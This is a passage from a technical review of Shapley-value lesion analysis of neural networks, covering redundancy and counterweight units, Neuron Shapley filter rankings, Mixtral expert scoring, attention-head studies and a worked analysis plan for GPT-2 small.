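Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they favor the opposite answer. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call units with negative slopes *counterweights*. They constantly oppose the core neurons, so weakening the core also weakens their opposition. The lines predicted results at intermediate values of $\lambda$ fairly well, which is evidence that the units don't stay idle until a threshold is reached. But the study covers one task, and the researchers selected units whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth.

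A backup and a counterweight can be hard to tell apart with lesions. Suppose P adds 1 to T. A second unit, Q, may be a backup that adds 0.7 only when P is lesioned, or a counterweight that subtracts 0.7 only when P is intact.

| | Q is a backup | Q is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| T with both intact | 1 | 0.3 |
| T with only P intact | 1 | 1 |
| T with only Q intact | 0.7 | 0 |
| Effect of lesioning only P | 0.3 | 0.3 |
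| Effect of lesioning only Q | 0 | −0.7 |
| Shapley value of P | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Shapley value of Q | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Interaction of P and Q | −0.7 | −0.7 |

P's direct effect is 1 in both columns, so the single lesion greatly understates it and the Shapley value understates it less. Self-repair and the interaction are also the same in both columns, and only Q's own scores differ. A single lesion misses the backup completely, whereas MSA gives it 0.35 for work it does only in a damaged network. P's Shapley value falls further with more backups. If eight other units could each fully replace P, all nine would score 1/9.

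In the formula, both versions of Q have a slope of −0.7. The backup also has an "own" contribution of 0.7, which P cancels, while the counterweight has none. The disagreement may therefore be smaller than it seems. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant, and their contribution grew step by step as the researchers lesioned more name movers. When Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the same circuit, seven followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

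### Practical checks

MSApy's table of credits shows how much each unit's marginal contribution varies. If it barely varies, the unit acts independently, and its Shapley value describes it well. If it varies a lot, sorting the credits by coalition size can reveal the cause, which the overall spread does not show. For example, half of each unit's credits are 0 and half are 1 in both the OR and the AND network. But restoring the other unit lowers the contribution from 1 to 0 in the OR network and raises it from 0 to 1 in the AND network.

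Aghilar and colleagues summarize the spread using the unit's contribution on its own, its smallest contribution and its largest. They count the drop from its contribution alone to the smallest as redundancy, and the rise from its contribution alone to the largest as synergy. This works for OR and AND, but it can miss redundancy that appears only when a third unit is intact. In the network where T needs A and at least one of B and C, B contributes nothing on its own, so this measure gives it no redundancy even though C can replace it. B's average contribution at each coalition size (0, 1/2 and 0) shows both the need for a partner and the redundancy. The extremes are also hard to estimate, because a sample may miss the coalition with the smallest contribution, and noise makes the smallest values too small and the largest too large.

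The next check is to lesion suspected pairs together. This takes three lesioned runs per pair, but a large layer has millions of pairs, so the analyst needs a way to choose which to test. Gong and colleagues lesion one important unit or group and then rescan all the others, which takes about two runs per candidate. For GPT-2 small, that is 284 runs for 141 candidate heads.

The scan needs a control because any large lesion may change how the remaining units behave. When Gong and colleagues repeated their scan after removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the backups no longer appeared. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used a similar control for an image model, replacing lesions with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the lesioned part computed. It found that compensation depended on the content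 of the lesioned part rather than the size of the disturbance.

Lesioning two units at a time can still fail to reveal redundancy among three or more. If any one of three units is enough to keep T on, lesioning two of them changes nothing. The interaction index reveals the redundancy because it includes coalitions in which the third unit is lesioned, and its value here is −1/2 for each pair.

Finally, the analyst can compare each unit's effect in large and small coalitions by lesioning it in the intact network and restoring it alone in the fully lesioned one. This takes about two runs per unit. A backup has a larger effect when the other units are lesioned, and a unit that needs partners has a larger effect when they are intact.

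Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the equivalent comparison with activation patching. They ranked attention heads by the effect of replacing each head's activation in a run on the original prompt, then by the effect of restoring it in a run on an altered prompt. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed by a single word. The correlation was 0.51 in the name task, where the prompts differed more, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Replacing activations missed the backup heads, while restoring them missed heads that detect repeated words, which matter only when other heads are active.

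Coalitions of intermediate size are also worth sampling. In a deep network, a unit restored alone may have no intact path to the target, so its effect would be zero whether it needs just one other unit or is irrelevant.

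## Using the method on trained networks

Most studies that apply Shapley values to trained deep networks take the network's output, or a score computed from it, as the target. They therefore show which units matter for a task but reveal much less about how units influence one another.

### Critical filters in image classifiers

*Neuron Shapley* (2020), whose sampling algorithm was described earlier, ranked all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by their contribution to the classifier's accuracy. A lesion fixed a filter's output at its mean over a set of images. The ranking was computed on 25,000 photographs and tested on another 25,000.

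| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 chosen at random | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | Random guessing |

So removing fewer than 0.2% of the filters was enough to disable the network. Removing the top 30 of 2,976 filters also destroyed the performance of a smaller classifier trained with dropout, even though dropout encourages filters to work independently.

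The ranking of filters depends on the quantity measured. To find filters that matter for one category, *Neuron Shapley* measured the share of that category's images that the network recognized, and excluded the 20% of filters that mattered most overall. Removing the 40 remaining filters that ranked highest for zebras, for example, made the network much worse at recognizing zebras but left its overall accuracy intact. One of the important filters for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include people's arms.

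The same approach can locate harmful filters. The smaller classifier, which judged gender from photographs of faces, was right for only 54.7% of Black women in a test set balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised this to 81.9%, and accuracy on the whole set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. In Inception-v3, removing 16 filters cut the success rate of an adversarial attack (tiny changes to an image that cause a chosen misclassification) from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell to 67%. The filters' scores for vulnerability and for accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.3. Removing filters is a weak defense, since an attacker who knows which ones are missing can design a new attack.

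Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, also measured vulnerability. They scored neurons by zeroing them and measuring how this affected the change in a classifier's loss when they added slight noise to its input. They then searched for inputs that activated as many high-scoring neurons as possible. They report that this exposed about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as earlier testing methods, and about five times as many errors from polluted training data.

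### Digits, experts and generated faces

The 2025 study by Dixit and colleagues covers three kinds of network. The target was the output in all three.

#### Digit classifiers

The digit classifiers had one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. Dixit and colleagues trained each size ten times without a penalty on large weights, ten times with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, and ten times with an L2 penalty, which shrinks them all. They then removed neurons from the 200-neuron networks.

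| Neurons removed | With a penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls to 50% |
| Bottom 160 | No effect | Slight drop |

The penalties concentrated the work in a few hubs that contributed to many digits. Without a penalty, more neurons shared the work, and some helped with certain digits while hurting performance on others. Weight size failed to predict importance in unpenalized networks just large enough for the task. Dixit and colleagues suggest this is because nearly every neuron matters in those networks.

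To measure how widely a network spreads its work, they use the entropy of the squared scores:

$$D = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\gamma_i^2}{\sum_j \gamma_j^2}$$

$D$ is 0 if one neuron has all the credit and 1 if all $N$ neurons have equal scores. It was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for 1, which is nearly a straight line. The network used similar sets of neurons for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

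$D$ also fell as the networks grew, but part of that decline comes from the formula. If 20 neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, $D$ is 0.77 in a network of 50 neurons and 0.57 in a network of 200. Comparing penalized and unpenalized networks of the same size avoids this problem. A high $D$ doesn't imply robustness, because the OR and AND networks have the same scores but only the OR network still works after losing a source. The evidence that unpenalized networks are more robust comes from the removal test.

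#### Experts in Mixtral

Mixtral 8x7B is a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each, and two experts in each layer process each token. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on nine tasks. Three tasks covered different kinds of arithmetic, with 30 problems each. Five involved identifying a different language each, from 15 sentences, and the last was naming capital cities.

Early layers mattered for every task. Arithmetic also relied on the middle layers, and naming capitals on the last ones. An expert's scores were similar across all tasks in the first six layers, but only within a domain in later layers, which suggests that deeper experts specialize.

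One expert near the input stood out because removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, to about 74% if the drop is relative or 72% if it is in percentage points. Removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. (The paper places this expert in the "first layer" but counts layers from zero, so it is probably in the second.)

The removal test used a separate dataset, GSM8K, which consists of math word problems for schoolchildren. The model solved about 65% of them. Removing experts in order of their arithmetic scores had these effects:

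| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked | Slight increase |
| Lowest 5 | 4% drop |
| Lowest 70 | 14% drop |
| One high-ranked | About the same drop as for the lowest 70 |
| Top 40 | Falls to zero |

The ranking therefore carried over to harder problems than the ones that produced it. The slight increase suggests that the router, which assigns text to experts, sometimes chooses an expert that makes the answer worse. Dixit and colleagues attribute the small loss from removing 70 experts to redundancy, but the tasks may also have rarely used those experts. Analyzing interactions could help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this.

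#### A face generator

The third network had 1,987 filters in six layers and generated faces. For each filter, Dixit and colleagues computed a contribution to every pixel of 32 faces. Filters in the first layer affected large facial features, and those in later layers affected edges and textures, the reverse of the usual order in an image classifier. The last layer's three filters produced red, green and blue.

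They then grouped filters with similar contributions and lesioned whole groups. Lesioning the group for brown hair turned the faces blond, and lesioning the group for teeth made the faces smile with closed lips. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth left a dark patch where the eyes should have been. The grouping used the absolute value of the correlation between two filters' contributions, so a group could contain both a filter that darkens hair and one that lightens it. Lesioning a group may therefore remove opposing effects together.

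This analysis comes closest to an influence matrix, because every pixel is a separate target. The generator is feedforward, so the same runs could also have shown how earlier filters influence later ones, but Dixit and colleagues recorded only the image. They also point out that MSA shows what a unit contributes but not how.

### What removal tests prove

The usual way to validate these scores is to remove the top-ranked units and measure the output. This test shows that the chosen units matter jointly, but another ranking might also pass it. Suppose units A and B together contribute 0.6 to an output as long as either is intact, and units C and D add 0.2 each, so the intact output is 1. Single lesions give A and B an effect of 0 each and C and D an effect of 0.2 each, while the Shapley values are 0.3 each for A and B and 0.2 each for C and D. The table shows the output that remains after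 removing units by each ranking.

| Ranking | Top one removed | Top two removed | Bottom two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lesions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Single lesions always identify the unit that causes the most damage when removed alone. In this network, the Shapley ranking does better when two units are removed together. It is also safer to use for pruning this network, because pruning based on single lesions would delete both A and B.

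*Neuron Shapley* made this comparison in a trained network. For the four categories it presents, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those with the largest single-lesion effects, the largest weights or the strongest responses. It also compared its scores with neuron conductance, which sums a filter's gradient-based contribution as the input changes gradually from a baseline to the actual image.

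| Test | Shapley values | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing | 30 | About 60 |
| Recognition of carousels without the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Recognition of carousels without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the balanced faces after removing harmful filters | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to block the adversarial attack | 16 | 20 |
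| Accuracy on ordinary images after blocking it | 67% | 53.2% |

The comparison in the first row is not quite fair, because the Shapley values used 25,000 images and conductance used 100. For the carousels, both methods used the same 25 images, and the gap is large. Even so, the test favors Shapley values, because it measures the effect of joint lesions and Shapley values are computed from joint lesions.

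The reported running times were similar, 21 hours for Shapley values and 19 for conductance. But conductance should take far less time. One backward pass gives the gradient for every filter, so 100 images with 50 steps each need about 5,000 backward passes, whereas *Neuron Shapley* counts about 46 million. This speed makes gradient scores attractive for a first selection, even if their ranking is worse.

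There is less evidence for the other networks. Dixit and colleagues compared high-ranked units with low-ranked ones, but did not report removing units at random or by another method's ranking. Their results show that the Shapley values contain information about importance, but do not show that nine days of computation revealed more about Mixtral than 256 single lesions would have.

To validate an entry in an influence matrix, the analyst has to record the target unit and check on new inputs that lesioning its highest-ranked sources changes its activity more than lesioning other sources does. Lesion tests that measure only the network's output cannot validate a map of influence between units, because three networks in an earlier section gave identical results for every coalition of A and B, even though A influenced B in only one of them.

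Retraining adds a further complication in some pruning studies. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) scores the neurons of an existing network, and its empty coalition is the network with a whole layer removed, which performs at chance. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, notes that valuing a coalition may instead require training a network built from the coalition's components. Scores computed that way measure how useful it is to have a component available during training. They give little information about what the component does in an already trained network, because the other components can learn to compensate for its absence.

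### Attention heads and circuits

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, scored the 144 attention heads in each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. As before, the target was the output, measured by how accurately a classifier built on the model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair. They did this for 67 grammatical constructions, then sorted the constructions into ten clusters by which heads mattered for each.

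Six of the ten clusters had similar counterparts in the two models, and many matched categories from linguistics. Fekete and Bjerva used a more demanding removal test than most, removing the top ten heads for one construction and testing the model on all the others. In three of the six BERT clusters they compared, this did significantly more damage to constructions in the same cluster than to the rest, which happened in only 2 of 125 random clusters. The test therefore shows that some heads matter for particular kinds of grammar, not just for the model's performance overall.

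The clusters are less certain. They depend on the size of each head's score, but sampling for a head stopped once its score was clearly positive or negative, when the size could still be far off. Each removal order also stopped when fewer than half of the heads remained. Repeating the clustering for BERT reproduced the original clusters with a purity of only 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match and random clusters reach 0.28. RoBERTa's clusters were more stable, with a purity of 0.77.

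#### Shapley values without lesions

Several recent papers apply Shapley values to parts of language models without lesioning anything. *SHAPE* (2026) ranks experts for pruning by how often the router activates them together, and does not aim to recover exact Shapley values. This ranking needs no extra runs of the model, but routing counts alone cannot show whether an expert that the router often chooses makes the answers worse.

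*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama from the entropy of their attention patterns and counts only pairwise interactions. These scores are statistics of recorded activity, so they have the same weakness as correlations. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the players are inputs to a separate classifier that predicts whether a language model will answer correctly. A high score means that a head's measurements are informative, but the head itself may have no effect on the answer.

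#### Scores for pairs of components

Two papers come closer to mapping influence between components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores connections into an attention head. The head's query, key and value are the three players, and each takes its input from either the original prompt or an altered one. Three players form only eight coalitions, so the Shapley values are exact. Each value measures how much of the head's importance for the task depends on that input. The paper uses a different method to score the earlier components that feed each input, then combines those scores using the Shapley values as weights.

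Liu and colleagues applied their gradient-based path measure to an image transformer with 12 heads in each layer. They took two layers at a time and split the score for the correct category into contributions from signals that passed through a head in both layers, in one or in neither. Signals can skip the heads because each layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later layers read. The contributions from signals that passed through two heads form a 12-by-12 table, with one entry for each pair of heads. In layers 3 and 9, these contributions made up a small part of the total, but they included excitatory and inhibitory ones that partly canceled and often changed sign from one image to the next.

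Each entry in this table is the part of the output that passes through both heads. The entry is zero if the later head has no effect on the output for that image, even if it responds strongly to the earlier head. An influence matrix would still record that response.

### Choosing the units

An analyst first has to decide whether single neurons are sensible players. A trained network often represents a feature of its input as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. For example, suppose two features have strengths $f$ and $g$. Neuron N1 outputs $f + g$, N2 outputs $f - g$, and the target T averages the two, so its activity equals $f$.

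| $f$ | $g$ | N1 | N2 | T | Score of N1 | Score of N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

T does not depend on $g$, yet $g$ determines which neuron gets the credit. In the last row, $f$, the feature that T responds to, is absent, but both neurons have sizable scores of opposite sign. These scores correctly describe how T changes when N1 or N2 is removed, but they are misleading about what information reaches T. If the features are the players instead of the neurons, $f$ scores 1, 1 and 0 in the three rows and $g$ always scores 0.

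Lesioning a feature means subtracting its pattern from the activity of all the neurons that carry it, so the analyst must know the pattern. Researchers look for such patterns with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The sum never matches the activity exactly, so the analyst has to either treat the remainder as another player or keep it intact in every run, in which case it gets no credit.

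It is also unclear whether the dictionary's entries are the right units. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites a paper by Patrick Leask and colleagues titled *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. If a larger dictionary splits one entry into two, the scores of other players can change, as they do when an analyst splits a group of units. The entries may also have only a small advantage over neurons, judging by the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The "memories" in that title belong to the model's own feedforward layers.

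Lesioning larger components avoids part of the problem. If the analyst always lesions N1 and N2 together, the pair scores 1, 1 and 0, the same as $f$. But the pair would also get the credit if T responded to $g$ instead. Using heads, experts or layers as players can therefore show where an influence comes from, but not which feature carries it.

### A worked plan for a transformer

Suppose an analyst wants to know what influences one attention head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. As in the previous section, the model has to supply the name "Mary". The analyst measures the target head's attention to that name. The nine earlier layers contain 108 heads and nine feedforward blocks, for a total of 117 possible sources of influence. A lesion replaces a component's output with its mean over similar prompts.

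**1. Narrowing the candidates.** The analyst first lesions each source alone, which takes 117 runs per prompt. Single lesions miss backups, so she then lesions the three strongest sources together and rescans the other 114. She keeps the 20 components with the largest effects in either scan. If she starts from thousands of neurons or dictionary entries instead, she can first narrow them down with gradient scores.

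**2. Check the selection.** The other 97 components stay intact in every later run, so they can't receive any credit. Lesioning all 20 chosen components at once shows how much of the target's attention does not depend on them. If most of it remains, either an important component was left out of the selection or the attention comes from the prompt without much processing.

**3. Running all 1,048,576 coalitions** at 10 milliseconds each takes almost three hours per prompt, or about six days for 50 prompts. Coalitions that differ only in later layers can share the computation for the earlier layers. If the components are spread evenly over the nine layers, this reduces the work to about a seventh, or less than a day for all 50 prompts. With 16 components there are only 65,536 coalitions.

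The results have no sampling error for these prompts, and the analyst can compute every interaction index from the same table of coalitions. If she also records a suitable quantity for each of the 20 components in these runs, such as a head's attention to a particular word, she gets an influence matrix for all of them.

**4. Test the direct routes.** The analyst removes one source's output from the target head's input and holds all the other components at their intact outputs. This takes one run per source. A wiring diagram can't replace this test, because every component can read the output of every earlier layer through the residual stream. The analyst then repeats the test with the other 19 components lesioned, since the direct effect may depend on what else reaches the head. Removing the source's output from the query, key or value alone shows which of these it acts through.

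If a source has a score of 0.12 but cutting its direct route changes the target's attention by only 0.01 in both tests, the source probably influences the target through other components. To find them, the analyst cuts the source's connections to later components one at a time, then in pairs, in case one route can replace another.

**5. The analyst validates the ranking on new prompts.** She lesions the five sources with the highest Shapley values and records the target head's attention. She does the same for the five with the largest single-lesion effects and for several random sets of five from the 20. If the Shapley ranking predicts the target's response no better than the single lesions do, the first step would have been enough to find the main sources.
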